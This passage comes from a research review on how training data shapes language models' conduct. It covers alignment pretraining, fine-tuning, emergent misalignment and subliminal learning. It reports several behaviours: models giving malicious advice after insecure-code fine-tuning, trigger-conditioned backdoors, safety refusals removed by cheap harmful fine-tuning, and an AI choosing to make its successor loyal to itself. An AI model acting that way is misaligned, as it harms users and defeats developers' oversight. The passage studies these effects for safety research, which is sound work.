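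However, Maini and colleagues (2025), whose work O'Brien and colleagues discuss, also found that models pretrained on text filtered for harmful content were sometimes easier to attack after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on knowledge, which is precise and comes from a few documents, but not on propensities such as toxicity, which a model can show without special knowledge. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) gives a possible reason. It reports that a method for erasing knowledge worked poorly on toxicity, which is distributed across many layers of a model.

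Keeping toxic text is risky because training a model to behave well tends to bypass the mechanism behind toxic output without removing it, so further fine-tuning can bring the toxic output back. Li and colleagues take this finding from earlier research as their starting point. A company that controls its own model can keep the correction in place, but once it releases the weights, anyone can leave out the steering and use the more toxic model underneath.

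### Adding examples of good conduct

A developer who keeps bad text can also outweigh it with good text during pretraining. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) tested this with text about AI. They suspected that a model trained on stories and articles about AI systems deceiving people or seizing power learns to expect such behaviour of an AI assistant, and then behaves that way when told it is one.

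Researchers pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. The first used ordinary text. For the second, they used a blocklist to remove the roughly 9% of documents that discussed AI, including fictional AI villains. The other two used ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. One model got documents in which the AI behaves badly, and the other got documents in which it behaves well. In the documents about good behaviour, the AI often considers the bad option and explains why it rejects it.

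The models then answered thousands of questions, each describing a short scenario and offering two actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote some of the questions from articles and others from textbooks. Tice and colleagues generated synthetic documents about situations like those in the article questions, but none for the textbook questions. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option before any post-training.

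| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would give 50%, so the unfiltered model's 45% may reflect near-random choice more than a tendency to misbehave. The drop to 9% is much harder to explain by random choice, and the textbook results make it unlikely that the model had merely memorised answers. Adding good examples also worked far better than filtering. A model that has read nothing about AI in difficult situations has little to guide it when it faces one.

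The effect persisted after post-training. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs, then asked them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The unfiltered model still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with extra documents about well-behaved AI. Adding those documents only in the last 1% of pretraining worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. The drawback was a drop of two to four points in average score on seven tests of ability.

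After post-training, the model trained on extra text about badly behaved AI behaved better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that this may be the same effect Li and colleagues found with 4chan data.

These experiments studied the effects of text about how AI systems behave, not text by skilled people who break norms. An article about a deceptive AI describes a violation but doesn't demonstrate the skill of deceiving. The results do suggest that a developer can teach conduct through a separate body of text and leave the rest of the corpus unchanged, including the work of its skilled authors. But the separate text came to roughly five billion tokens, which is possible only because language models wrote it.

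### Labelling conduct and skill

Labelling lets a model train on all the text while learning which passages show acceptable conduct. The developer scores each passage, puts a tag such as "good" or "bad" in front of it and trains the model as usual. Since the tag helps predict what follows, the model learns to write differently after each one. When the model is used, the developer always supplies the "good" tag. Korbak and colleagues tested this in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) and found that, of the methods they compared, it best balanced avoiding unwanted text with preserving ability.

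Labels can also describe skill. The couriers' uniforms showed only who was driving, so asking for a trusted courier also meant asking for a slow one. If every run instead has one tag for legality and another for the driver's skill, the developer can ask for legal driving by a skilled courier. The clone then takes A on 17% of runs and B on 83%, the same result as DexDICE. But this works because skilled couriers sometimes drive legally. If they never did, no run would be tagged both legal and skilled, and the clone would have to guess what the combination means. A language model might guess well, since it has seen skill and decency together in other contexts.

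Li and colleagues compared their approach with two kinds of label from earlier work: a numerical toxicity score before each passage, and a sentence describing the passage as toxic or non-toxic. When they used the labels to request non-toxic text, the ToxiGen score was 22.0 with numbers and 19.0 with sentences, compared with 41.4 for the clean model. The labels helped less on RealToxicityPrompts, where the scores were 28.3 and 30.1, compared with 31.2. Each prompt in that test begins a passage that tends to turn toxic, and the prompt may have influenced the model more than the label did. Labels also raised the loss to a little over 2.7. Li and colleagues attribute this kind of increase to the artificial strings, which distort the language the model learns.

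There is some evidence that labels affect what models learn, as well as how they write. Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned models on text in which one tag marked useful information and another marked useless information (*Implicit Meta-Learning May Lead Language Models to Trust More Reliable Sources*, 2024). In later training, the models made more use of new text with the "useful" tag. A developer might therefore be able to label a skilled violator's text as reliable on facts but unreliable on conduct. This would work only if the model could distinguish the two kinds of reliability, which these experiments didn't test.

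Labels are only as accurate as the classifier that assigns them. Anyone who can put the "bad" tag in a prompt can also still elicit the bad behaviour, so labelling works better for a model whose developer controls the prompt than for one whose weights are public.

### What screening by content misses

Filters and labels both judge text by what it appears to show. As in the example of the always-correct user, every reply in a dataset can be unobjectionable while the dataset as a whole teaches a model to agree with everyone. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke et al., 2026) found that adding clean data does not reliably weaken the effect of bad data.

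In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to predict how a dataset will affect a model before anyone trains on it. A language model reads samples from the dataset and rates how consistently they push towards a particular failure, such as flattery or deception, and how broadly they push towards bad behaviour in general. A simple statistical model combines these ratings with how often that failure usually appears after training and how prone the target model already is to it. Given one case where the failure emerged and one where it didn't, the method gave the first a higher probability 80% of the time. The best language model asked directly for a forecast did so 65% of the time.

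They then used the forecasts to help a classifier decide which of 1,000 ordinary chatbot conversations to delete. All of the conversations had passed OpenAI's moderation filter. On multiple-choice tests, models trained on the remaining conversations became less misaligned than models trained on the full set. Filtering with forecasts did at least as well as filtering without them on all four models. The results were mixed when compared with deleting the same number of conversations at random. In longer simulated conversations with one of the models, the advantage over no filtering was within the margin of error.

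A pretraining corpus is many millions of times larger than these fine-tuning sets. Reading samples from it would take little work, but a forecast about the whole corpus would do little to help a developer decide which documents to remove.

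## Pretraining on everyone, then fine-tuning on a trusted few

Most developers of language models leave most of the pretraining text unchanged, then correct the model by fine-tuning it on a small, chosen set of examples. If this works, the model gets its skill from pretraining and its values from fine-tuning.

Applied literally, the recipe fails for the couriers. If a clone of the pooled runs trains for long enough on the trusted couriers' runs alone, it will take A 90% of the time, because the second stage overwrites what it learned in the first. Language models can avoid this because the trusted set covers only a tiny share of the situations they meet. A thousand example replies may include nothing about kidney disease, so to answer a question about it, the model has to combine the medicine it learned in pretraining with a general lesson from the examples. The recipe solves the two-source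 problem only if that lesson is the right one.

### From 80 texts to a thousand examples

Irene Solaiman and Christy Dennison of OpenAI gave an early demonstration in 2021 with PALMS, short for Process for Adapting Language Models to Society. They wrote 80 short texts that answered questions on sensitive subjects in line with a chosen set of values, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on them. Human raters found that the resulting models followed the chosen values better than the original models and control models fine-tuned on neutral text. Scores on ability tests hardly changed. The effect was stronger in larger models, which suggests that they need less instruction to behave as intended. But the test questions covered the same kinds of subject as the 80 texts, so the results are only weak evidence of how the models would behave on other subjects.

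LIMA (2023), by Chunting Zhou and colleagues at Meta, applied the idea to a general assistant. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen pairs of prompts and replies, without reinforcement learning. Raters judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis.

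LIMA provided much less evidence about values. Only 13 of the training prompts were malicious or toxic, and the model replied safely to 24 of the 30 sensitive test prompts. It was more likely to fail when the bad intention was implicit.

Later research supports part of the hypothesis. Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). The trained models did better with one try at each problem, but the original models solved more problems with many tries. Training had apparently made the models more likely to use solutions they could already find. This can look like a new ability when models get few tries. A model that solves a problem once in 50 tries on average has a 98% chance of solving it at least once in 200, but someone who lets it try only once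 will probably conclude that it can't.

*ProRL* (2025) reports that, with longer reinforcement learning, a model also solved problems that the original model had failed to solve no matter how many times it tried. Post-training now accounts for very large gains, such as Kimi's in exploiting software flaws. Some of that gain may have been latent ability, but "only selects" seems a poor description of training on this scale. It still seems fair for what a thousand examples do. A developer who uses a long post-training stage to build skill can't treat everything the model learns there as values from a trusted few.

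### Combining one model's knowledge with another's fine-tuning

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, tested the division between the two stages directly. Their method, emulated fine-tuning, combines the pretraining of one model with the fine-tuning of another. For each possible next token y, it computes

P(y) = L(y) × f(y)/s(y) ÷ Z.

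Here L is the probability from the large base model, which has only had pretraining. The small model's probability is s before fine-tuning and f afterwards, so f/s measures what fine-tuning changed. Dividing by Z, the sum of L × f/s over all tokens, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

One of their examples is the question of where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small fine-tuned model responds with a place but can't identify the right one. The large base model has learned the facts but may give the year of his birth instead. The probabilities below are invented to show the calculation.

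| Next token | Large base | Small base | Small fine-tuned | Ratio f/s | L × f/s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris (correct) | 45% | 20% | 40% | 2.00 | 0.900 | 81% |
| Boston | 5% | 20% | 50% | 2.50 | 0.125 | 11% |
| 1955 | 50% | 60% | 10% | 0.17 | 0.083 | 8% |

The combination gives the right answer 81% of the time, while the large base model and the small fine-tuned model each do so less than half the time. The small model's mistaken preference for Boston carries over too, but the large model's knowledge outweighs it.

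When all three probabilities come from models of the same size, L and s cancel and the formula returns the fine-tuned model, whatever fine-tuning taught it. Only experiments that mix sizes are therefore informative. Mitchell and colleagues mixed sizes within three families of models, including Llama-2 at 7 and 70 billion parameters, using 256 prompts from each of two datasets. Using a larger model for pretraining mostly improved factual accuracy, while using a larger one for fine-tuning mostly improved helpfulness. Combining large-scale pretraining with small-scale fine-tuning achieved nearly 70% of the accuracy gain that a fully fine-tuned large model would have brought.

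GPT-4 assigned the scores, which makes the result less certain. It agreed with human raters only 61% of the time on whether a reply contained any factual error. When the researchers checked 30 of the disagreements themselves, they agreed with GPT-4 in 77% of them.

Helpfulness isn't the same as good values, but another of their experiments comes closer to the two-source problem. They fine-tuned one small model only for helpfulness and another only for harmlessness, then blended the two changes in different proportions when generating text. This let them adjust the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness without retraining. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter base model with the 70-billion one improved the whole range of trade-offs, so more knowledge from pretraining did not undo the harmlessness training.

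The method can fail when the large, skilled model can misbehave in ways the small one can't detect. Suppose the large model can produce a sentence that subtly misleads an investor. If the small model can't distinguish that sentence from an honest one, fine-tuning barely changes the probability it assigns to the sentence. The ratio is then close to 1, so it does little to correct the large model's tendency to mislead.

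Running three models at once also takes a lot of compute. *Portable Reward Tuning* (Chijiwa, Hasegawa et al., 2025) replaces the two small models with one that directly outputs a reward r for each token. The final probability is proportional to the base model's probability times exp(r). The reward model trains on the same examples as ordinary fine-tuning, and a developer can later attach it to a newer base model with the same vocabulary. In tests on images and text, it was about as accurate as emulated fine-tuning and used less compute to run. Chijiwa and colleagues also prove that behaviour changes little if the new base model is close to the old one. A much more capable model is unlikely to be close to its predecessor, so this guarantee is weakest for the upgrades where the method would be most useful.

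### Replacing the values of a finished model

Many organisations start from another company's finished model, which already has both skills and values. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London re-aligned such a model before adding legal and other professional skills. They started with Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Their trusted source was the Public AI Constitution, an openly developed statement of principles for AI, and they focused on political, historical and social subjects where credible accounts differ or states take official positions.

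They first edited the model's weights without training it. One set of prompts elicited the unwanted behaviour and another was neutral. The difference between the model's average activations on the two sets gave a direction v, scaled to length one. They then changed selected weight matrices W to W′ so that

vᵀW′ = (1 − λ)vᵀW,

which removes a fraction λ of whatever those components write along that direction.

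Many edits meet this condition, but some do less damage than others. The usual edit subtracts along v itself. Chen and colleagues instead put more of the correction in coordinates where changes affect the model's predictions less. Suppose v has only two coordinates, 0.8 and 0.6, and the predictions are nine times as sensitive to the first as to the second. To remove everything along v, the usual edit uses corrections of 0.8 and 0.6, while theirs uses about 0.21 and 1.39. Multiplying each squared correction by its sensitivity and adding the results gives an estimated disturbance of 6.1 for the usual edit and 2.3 for theirs. In the real model, their method reached each target for reducing the unwanted behaviour with 51% to 80% less KL divergence from the original model.

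The second step was DPO. Subject-matter experts corrected a model's replies, making only small edits where those were enough, and the training favoured the corrected version over the original. Other AI models rewrote further replies to follow the constitution. This is a sensible way to build a trusted set because the two replies in a pair can show similar knowledge and differ mainly in conduct, as if an inspector had taken a skilled courier's run and changed only the illegal turn. The learner is then less likely to copy the slowness of its trusted demonstrators.

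The re-aligned model, called Snowdon, gained roughly 75 points on a 100-point test of geopolitically contested questions. Its average on 18 ability tests stayed within a point of the original model's, and its refusal rate for unsafe requests fell by 0.8 percentage points. All these figures come from non-reasoning mode, in which the model answers without first working through the problem in writing. According to the Thomson Reuters–Imperial lab's summary, the edit merges into the weights, so it adds no parameters and no delay.

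The evidence is less favorable in reasoning mode. The table gives scores out of 100 for the original model, Snowdon and the final Thomson model, which was also trained further on knowledge and skills.

| Test in reasoning mode | Qwen3.5 | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 | 97.3 |
| Average of 24 test scores | 73.0 | 73.6 | 78.5 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 74.6 | 75.3 |
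| Legal research reports | 87.3 | 78.4 | 88.9 |
| Legal agent tasks | 70.6 | 56.3 | 85.7 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 42.2 | 60.3 |
| Resistance to adversarial prompts | 95.9 | 78.8 | 93.4 |

Snowdon's average looks unchanged partly because it includes political neutrality, which the re-alignment targeted. The average of the other 23 scores falls from 74.0 to 73.1. A developer who looked only at the average would miss large changes in both directions, including a loss of 14 points on legal agent tasks.

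The fall in robustness may be the most worrying. That score combines two tests. The first checks whether a model detects that a legal question lacks necessary facts, and Snowdon did almost as well on it as Qwen. The second checks whether a model resists an instruction to rely on an overruled precedent. If the two tests count equally, the score on the second test fell from about 81 to 33.

Snowdon also did much worse on 11,167 adversarial cases, in both modes, although the smaller test of refusals had shown almost no loss. Evasive answers about politics and appropriate refusals may depend on some of the same internal mechanisms, so the edit may have weakened both. Snowdon's perfect score in non-reasoning mode on a test that penalises needless refusals is consistent with this. An AI model graded the adversarial cases, and the researchers did not check its grades against human judgement.

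Thomson's later training recovered most of these losses, so the re-alignment doesn't seem to have done lasting damage. But that training included 200 billion tokens of selected text, more DPO and reinforcement learning, so the recovery doesn't show that the value edit alone would have been safe.

Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, tried a much simpler kind of re-alignment. They asked three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to rate statements expressing ten basic human values, such as security or achievement, from 1 to 6. For each value, they fine-tuned a version of the model to rate that value's statements 1 and keep its other ratings the same. On new statements, ratings of the target value fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points on average, while ratings of the others moved by 0.2 to 0.6.

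The change extended to behaviour, though unevenly. The researchers tested this on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. On average, all three models' judgements shifted as expected, but more than three times as much in one model as in another. Training against conformity changed the ratings without producing the expected judgements. The statements used in that training mostly described restraint and obedience, and rewriting them to describe actions moved the judgements in the expected direction. With a small trusted set, phrasing can apparently matter as much as content.

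The ten fine-tuned versions of each model lost an average of 1.3 to 2.3 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 0.2 to 2.0 points on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Nie and colleagues do not consider this a catastrophic loss of ability. They compared these versions with the original models, so part of the loss may come from training on thousands of single-number answers rather than from the change in values.

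Some values are harder to separate from performance. In text adventures that reward completing goals, the models trained to put less weight on achievement scored fewer points and committed fewer ethical violations, because the emphasis on achievement had contributed to both the points and the violations.

### What a small set teaches

A model could usually learn several different lessons from a small trusted set. If every trustworthy reply is also formal, the model may learn to be formal rather than trustworthy. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models learn a user's values rather than surface preferences such as formality. They showed each model 5, 20 or 40 choices by a user who always preferred, for instance, a formal assistant that avoids harm over an informal one that is fair. The model then had to predict whether this user would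 choose a formal assistant that is fair or an informal one that avoids harm.

Across 400 such combinations, nine models followed the value only 30% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. All nine scored below chance, and larger models did slightly worse. Explicitly telling the models to follow the value helped somewhat, but they still chose the superficial feature more often.

The models learned from examples in the prompt, without changing their weights, so fine-tuning might produce different results. The examples also don't determine an answer, since both features predict every choice. Most people would probably expect someone to care more about harm than formality, but that expectation is another of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann showed a learner needs.

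More examples of the same kind would not settle the question, just as we could not learn why the trusted couriers avoid C from more of their runs. But if the user follows one of the two rules 95% of the time, choosing an informal assistant that avoids harm over a formal one that is fair even once shifts the odds by a factor of 19 in favour of the value. A developer who has only a few trusted examples should therefore vary everything in them except the conduct they are meant to teach.

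Even when a model learns the intended value, its other values may change too. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. They trained four base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, towards one value at a time. One series of experiments used DPO with 4,000 pairs of replies per value, and another fine-tuned on generated examples. They then tested the models on 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions.

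They measure generalization as the share of the possible change that training produces. Suppose a model acts honestly in 60% of the relevant scenarios. If training it to be empathetic raises this to 80%, the score is (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5, because training closed half the gap to 100%. If honesty instead falls to 30%, the score is (0.3 − 0.6)/0.6 = −0.5. Repeating this for the 49 values with enough data for both kinds of training gives a table of 49 rows and 66 columns.

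Similarity between the descriptions of two values barely predicted these side effects. Its rank correlation with how much training on one value moved the other was only 0.05. The best methods, which compared the model's internal activations when it applied each value to examples, reached 0.45. The highest correlation any similarity score could have reached was about 0.89, because such a score is the same in both directions, while training on empathy may affect honesty differently from the way training on honesty affects empathy.

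A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in ranks, so it could help a developer choose which side effects to test for, but it can't replace the tests. Choosing values that sound harmless isn't enough either. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

### Whether fine-tuning removes old tendencies or covers them

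In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Lee, Bai and colleagues showed how training can bypass a toxic tendency without removing it. They used DPO to make GPT-2 less toxic and then examined its weights. The components that promote toxic words had hardly changed. Small changes to other weights kept the model's activations away from the region where those components switch on. The researchers brought the toxicity back by enlarging that region.

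Refusals are similarly fragile. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents. The model then followed harmful instructions it would previously have refused. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which had never learned the dangerous material, withstood fine-tuning for much longer. Tice and colleagues found that tendencies learned in pretraining from text about how AI systems behave can also survive ordinary post-training.

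The formula for emulated fine-tuning helps explain why a fine-tuned model is likely to relapse occasionally. In the formula, the fine-tuned model is the base model with each probability multiplied by a ratio, and in practice that ratio is never exactly zero. Suppose a base model abuses the user in 5% of replies and fine-tuning makes this 500 times rarer. The rate is then one in 10,000, so a service that sends 10,000 replies has a 63% chance of sending at least one abusive reply.

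There is also evidence that later training can weaken, and not only hide, what a model learned earlier. Chen and colleagues avoided a separate stage of ordinary supervised fine-tuning because it tends to make models forget skills quickly. Even with their precautions, Thomson scored about six points lower than Qwen on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line. If later training can erode skills, it can presumably erode bad habits too. But a lower score on a test of skill or toxicity doesn't prove that the model has lost the underlying skill or habit.

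The weight edit in Thomson looks more like removal. With λ = 1, the edited components can no longer write along the chosen direction, although the same information may also lie along other directions. Political neutrality kept rising through the later training, which might have exposed old tendencies if they had only been hidden. However, the reinforcement learning included rewards based on the constitution, so the developers were still reinforcing the new values. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) points out that the details of Qwen's original training remain unavailable, which makes it harder for anyone building on the model to know which old tendencies to look for.

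A more direct test is to train the model on the old behaviour and see how quickly it returns. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues suppressed an ability in one model, then trained a fresh network to imitate that model's outputs. The fresh network relearned the ability much more slowly than the suppressed model did. It had copied the first model's outputs but not its weights, which still held the ability. This method seems to actually remove the ability, but it takes a lot of compute because the new network has to learn every wanted skill from scratch.

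## How bad conduct spreads beyond the data that shows it

In the methods described so far, a learner picks up a violation from records that show it, so a developer could in principle find those records and delete, label or outweigh them. Two discoveries in 2025 made this look much harder for language models. The first, emergent misalignment, is the spread of bad behaviour from one narrow area to many others. The second, subliminal learning, occurs when a student model trained on a teacher model's output acquires one of the teacher's traits, even though the output has no visible connection with that trait.

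### The insecure-code experiment

In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported an experiment in which they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of a user asking for simple code and the assistant supplying code with a security flaw without mentioning it. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the resulting model gave malicious answers to a selection of unrelated questions 20% of the time, and to a larger set 5.9% of the time. When a user complained about her husband, it suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze. GPT-4o almost never gave such answers without this training.

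In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk about the work, Evans explains that training on secure code produced no misalignment, and that training on insecure code produced essentially none when the user had asked for it and given a reason, such as teaching a class. Flawed code was therefore not enough to cause misalignment, which seems to have depended on giving the code to someone who hadn't asked for it and might not notice.

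The researchers also compared the insecure-code model with one fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code model still refused most such requests, so a developer who tested only refusals would have missed the problem. GPT-3.5 Turbo was misaligned less often than GPT-4o, and GPT-4.1 was misaligned more often, which suggests that stronger models may be more vulnerable.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports the same effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. In sets of 6,000 mixed good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, but programming sets had to contain 75% insecure code. A set of skilled demonstrations with occasional violations might therefore be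 safe to learn from, although Wang and colleagues saw changes inside the model when only 5% of the examples were bad.

Some of the measured misalignment may have little to do with bad conduct in the data. *Position* (2026), a critique of research in this area, describes models fine-tuned on unusual but harmless preferences. Of the coherent answers, 54 of 918 (5.9%) counted as misaligned after training on odd aesthetic tastes, and 47 of 1,039 (4.5%) after training on crude bodily humour. An earlier study found 4.0% after training on insecure code. These figures come from different models and judges, but a rate of a few per cent is weak evidence that a model has learned malice.

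### Why a narrow lesson spreads

Evans's explanation is that an ordinary assistant would rarely give a novice insecure code, while a malicious one might do so often, so each training example pushes the model slightly towards malice. Suppose a model begins as 99% ordinary and 1% malicious, and that the ordinary assistant would insert a flaw 2% of the time and the malicious one 50%. One example multiplies the odds of malice by 25, from 1:99 to 25:99, which is a probability of about 20%. A second raises the probability to 86%. Inoculation prompting relies on the fact that if the user asks for insecure code, both assistants supply it about equally often, so the odds hardly change.

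Real training takes many small steps and doesn't follow this formula, but the direction should be the same. The formula also leaves out a third possibility that would fit the data just as well, an assistant that is malicious only when writing code. Evans suggests that the model changes more broadly because no training example discourages it. In another of the group's experiments, a model trained to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase also misbehaved in other ways only when the phrase was present. Contrasting examples can apparently confine the bad behaviour, though they may also make it harder to detect.

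The broader change may also be easier to learn. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) reports Soligo and colleagues' (2026) finding that harmful fine-tuning moves a model more readily towards general misalignment than towards misbehaviour confined to the training subject. Wang and colleagues found indirect support for this with reinforcement learning. Rewarding wrong answers caused broad misalignment, even though the model received only a score for each answer, which conveys much less information than an example to imitate. They infer that the model already had some representation of general bad conduct that the training amplified.

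Wang and colleagues looked for this representation in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activations into many features, each with its own direction. They picked out features that became more active after bad fine-tuning and tested the effect of strengthening or weakening them. The feature that stood out, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responded most strongly in pretraining text to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. On this account, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, and narrow fine-tuning selects one of the bad ones.

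Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the model switches to an evil persona. They used the original model's activations to measure how similar each test prompt was to the fine-tuning data. The further a prompt was from the data, the less misaligned the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models prompted to act as an evil character did not show this pattern. Presenting the same bad content as code instead of advice roughly halved the misalignment on average.

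Li and colleagues also compared the directions that separate misaligned from ordinary behaviour after different kinds of training. In one model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical. The directions for bad medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, with a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned. A developer therefore can't count on finding a single "bad conduct" direction to delete.

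These findings conflict less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues also found that different datasets activated different mixtures of features, with insecure code producing the most distinctive one. A feature for toxic characters could contribute to several kinds of misalignment without fully causing any of them, and its influence could weaken on prompts far from the training data.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues for another explanation, that narrow training wears away a model's earlier safety training. This can't fully explain the spread, because Evans reports that base models, which have no safety training to lose, also become misaligned. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on bad advice had about the same effect whether or not a model had learned to refuse harmful requests. With reinforcement learning, however, the models without safety training became more misaligned,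 so earlier safety training may provide some protection.

### Different kinds of misalignment

Most of this research reduces misalignment to a single rate. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduced EMERGE, a benchmark of 3,202 test items that measures eight kinds separately: toxic language, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, invented facts and flattery. For each fine-tuned model, the benchmark leaves out items on the subject of the training data, because bad medical advice from a model trained on bad medical advice is not evidence of spread.

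Researchers fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and bad behaviour barely increased in these controls. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment sometimes differed greatly in how often they showed each of the eight kinds measured. A developer who fine-tunes on data from skilled but badly behaved demonstrators should therefore test for several kinds of bad conduct, including some with no obvious connection to the demonstrators' own.

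### Traits hidden in numbers

Subliminal learning can spread bad conduct through training data in which nobody can find a bad example. In the original experiment, Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal, such as owls, and had it continue sequences of random-looking numbers. They removed any output that referred to the animal and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy also tended to name that animal as its favourite. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives "845, 778, 982" as an example of the data and "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" as the sort of reply a student learned to give. Students likewise became misaligned when they were trained on numbers, code or worked reasoning from misaligned teachers.

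Cloud and colleagues explained this with a theorem about students that start from the same weights as their teacher. Call the starting weights θ, and suppose that acquiring the trait moved the teacher to θ + εd, where d is a direction and ε is small. For a given input, let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about εJd. One small step of training to reduce the squared difference changes the student's weights by

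ηεJᵀJd,

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this change and the teacher's direction d is ηε|Jd|², which can't be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher on any input at all, unless the teacher's change left the outputs for that input untouched.

In a toy example, a model has two weights, u and v, both initially zero. It writes the number u + v, and its preference for owls is u. Raising u to 1 in one copy, the teacher, gives it a preference for owls and makes it write 1. Training another copy, the student, to write 1 raises both of its weights equally, to 0.5 each. The student now has half the teacher's preference for owls, although it saw only numbers. In a student with different weights, those that produce numbers might not affect the preference for owls, and the same training would then leave that preference unchanged.

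The theorem covers only a single small step, whereas real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests what happens over many steps, using small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student then learned to match only the teacher's spare outputs, and only on images of random noise.

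The student then recognised real digits 55% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction of training with the direction that would have improved digit recognition. The overlap was positive on 78% of steps but very small, with an average cosine of 0.0075. When they removed it, accuracy fell to 10%, though the student matched the spare outputs just as well. So a very small overlap can transmit a trait if it persists for long enough. But removing the overlap requires knowing the trait in advance.

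### Whether the student must share the teacher's weights

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, June 2026) offers a more specific explanation for language models. Telling a model to love cats has roughly the same effect as adding a steering vector to its activations, which also slightly changes the numbers the model writes. A student model trained to write those numbers acquires a similar vector, and with it the preference for cats.

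Their experiments support both parts of this account. When the researchers removed the vector from a teacher while it was writing the numbers, students learned little or nothing about the animal from it. In students that had already acquired the trait, undoing the change along the learned vector removed more than half of the trait-related behaviour. Across 16 animals, the preferences that a vector could induce directly were mostly the ones that students picked up from numbers. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect, and no preference for those animals transferred.

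Blank and colleagues argue that a vector's side effects on numbers are specific to each model, which would explain why traits don't pass between different models. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) also gives evidence that details of the weights matter. Adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student made transfer 1.9 times as strong in one model family and 1.3 times in another.

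*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) then found transfer between models that shared none of their starting weights, pretraining data, size or architecture. The researchers used small base models, mainly Pythia-160M, and varied these properties in different combinations. They trained students on a biased teacher's numbers and measured how much more probable the teacher's favourite animal was in each student than in a matched control. The table shows how many students gave the animal a higher probability than any control did, and the median gain among those students.

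| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
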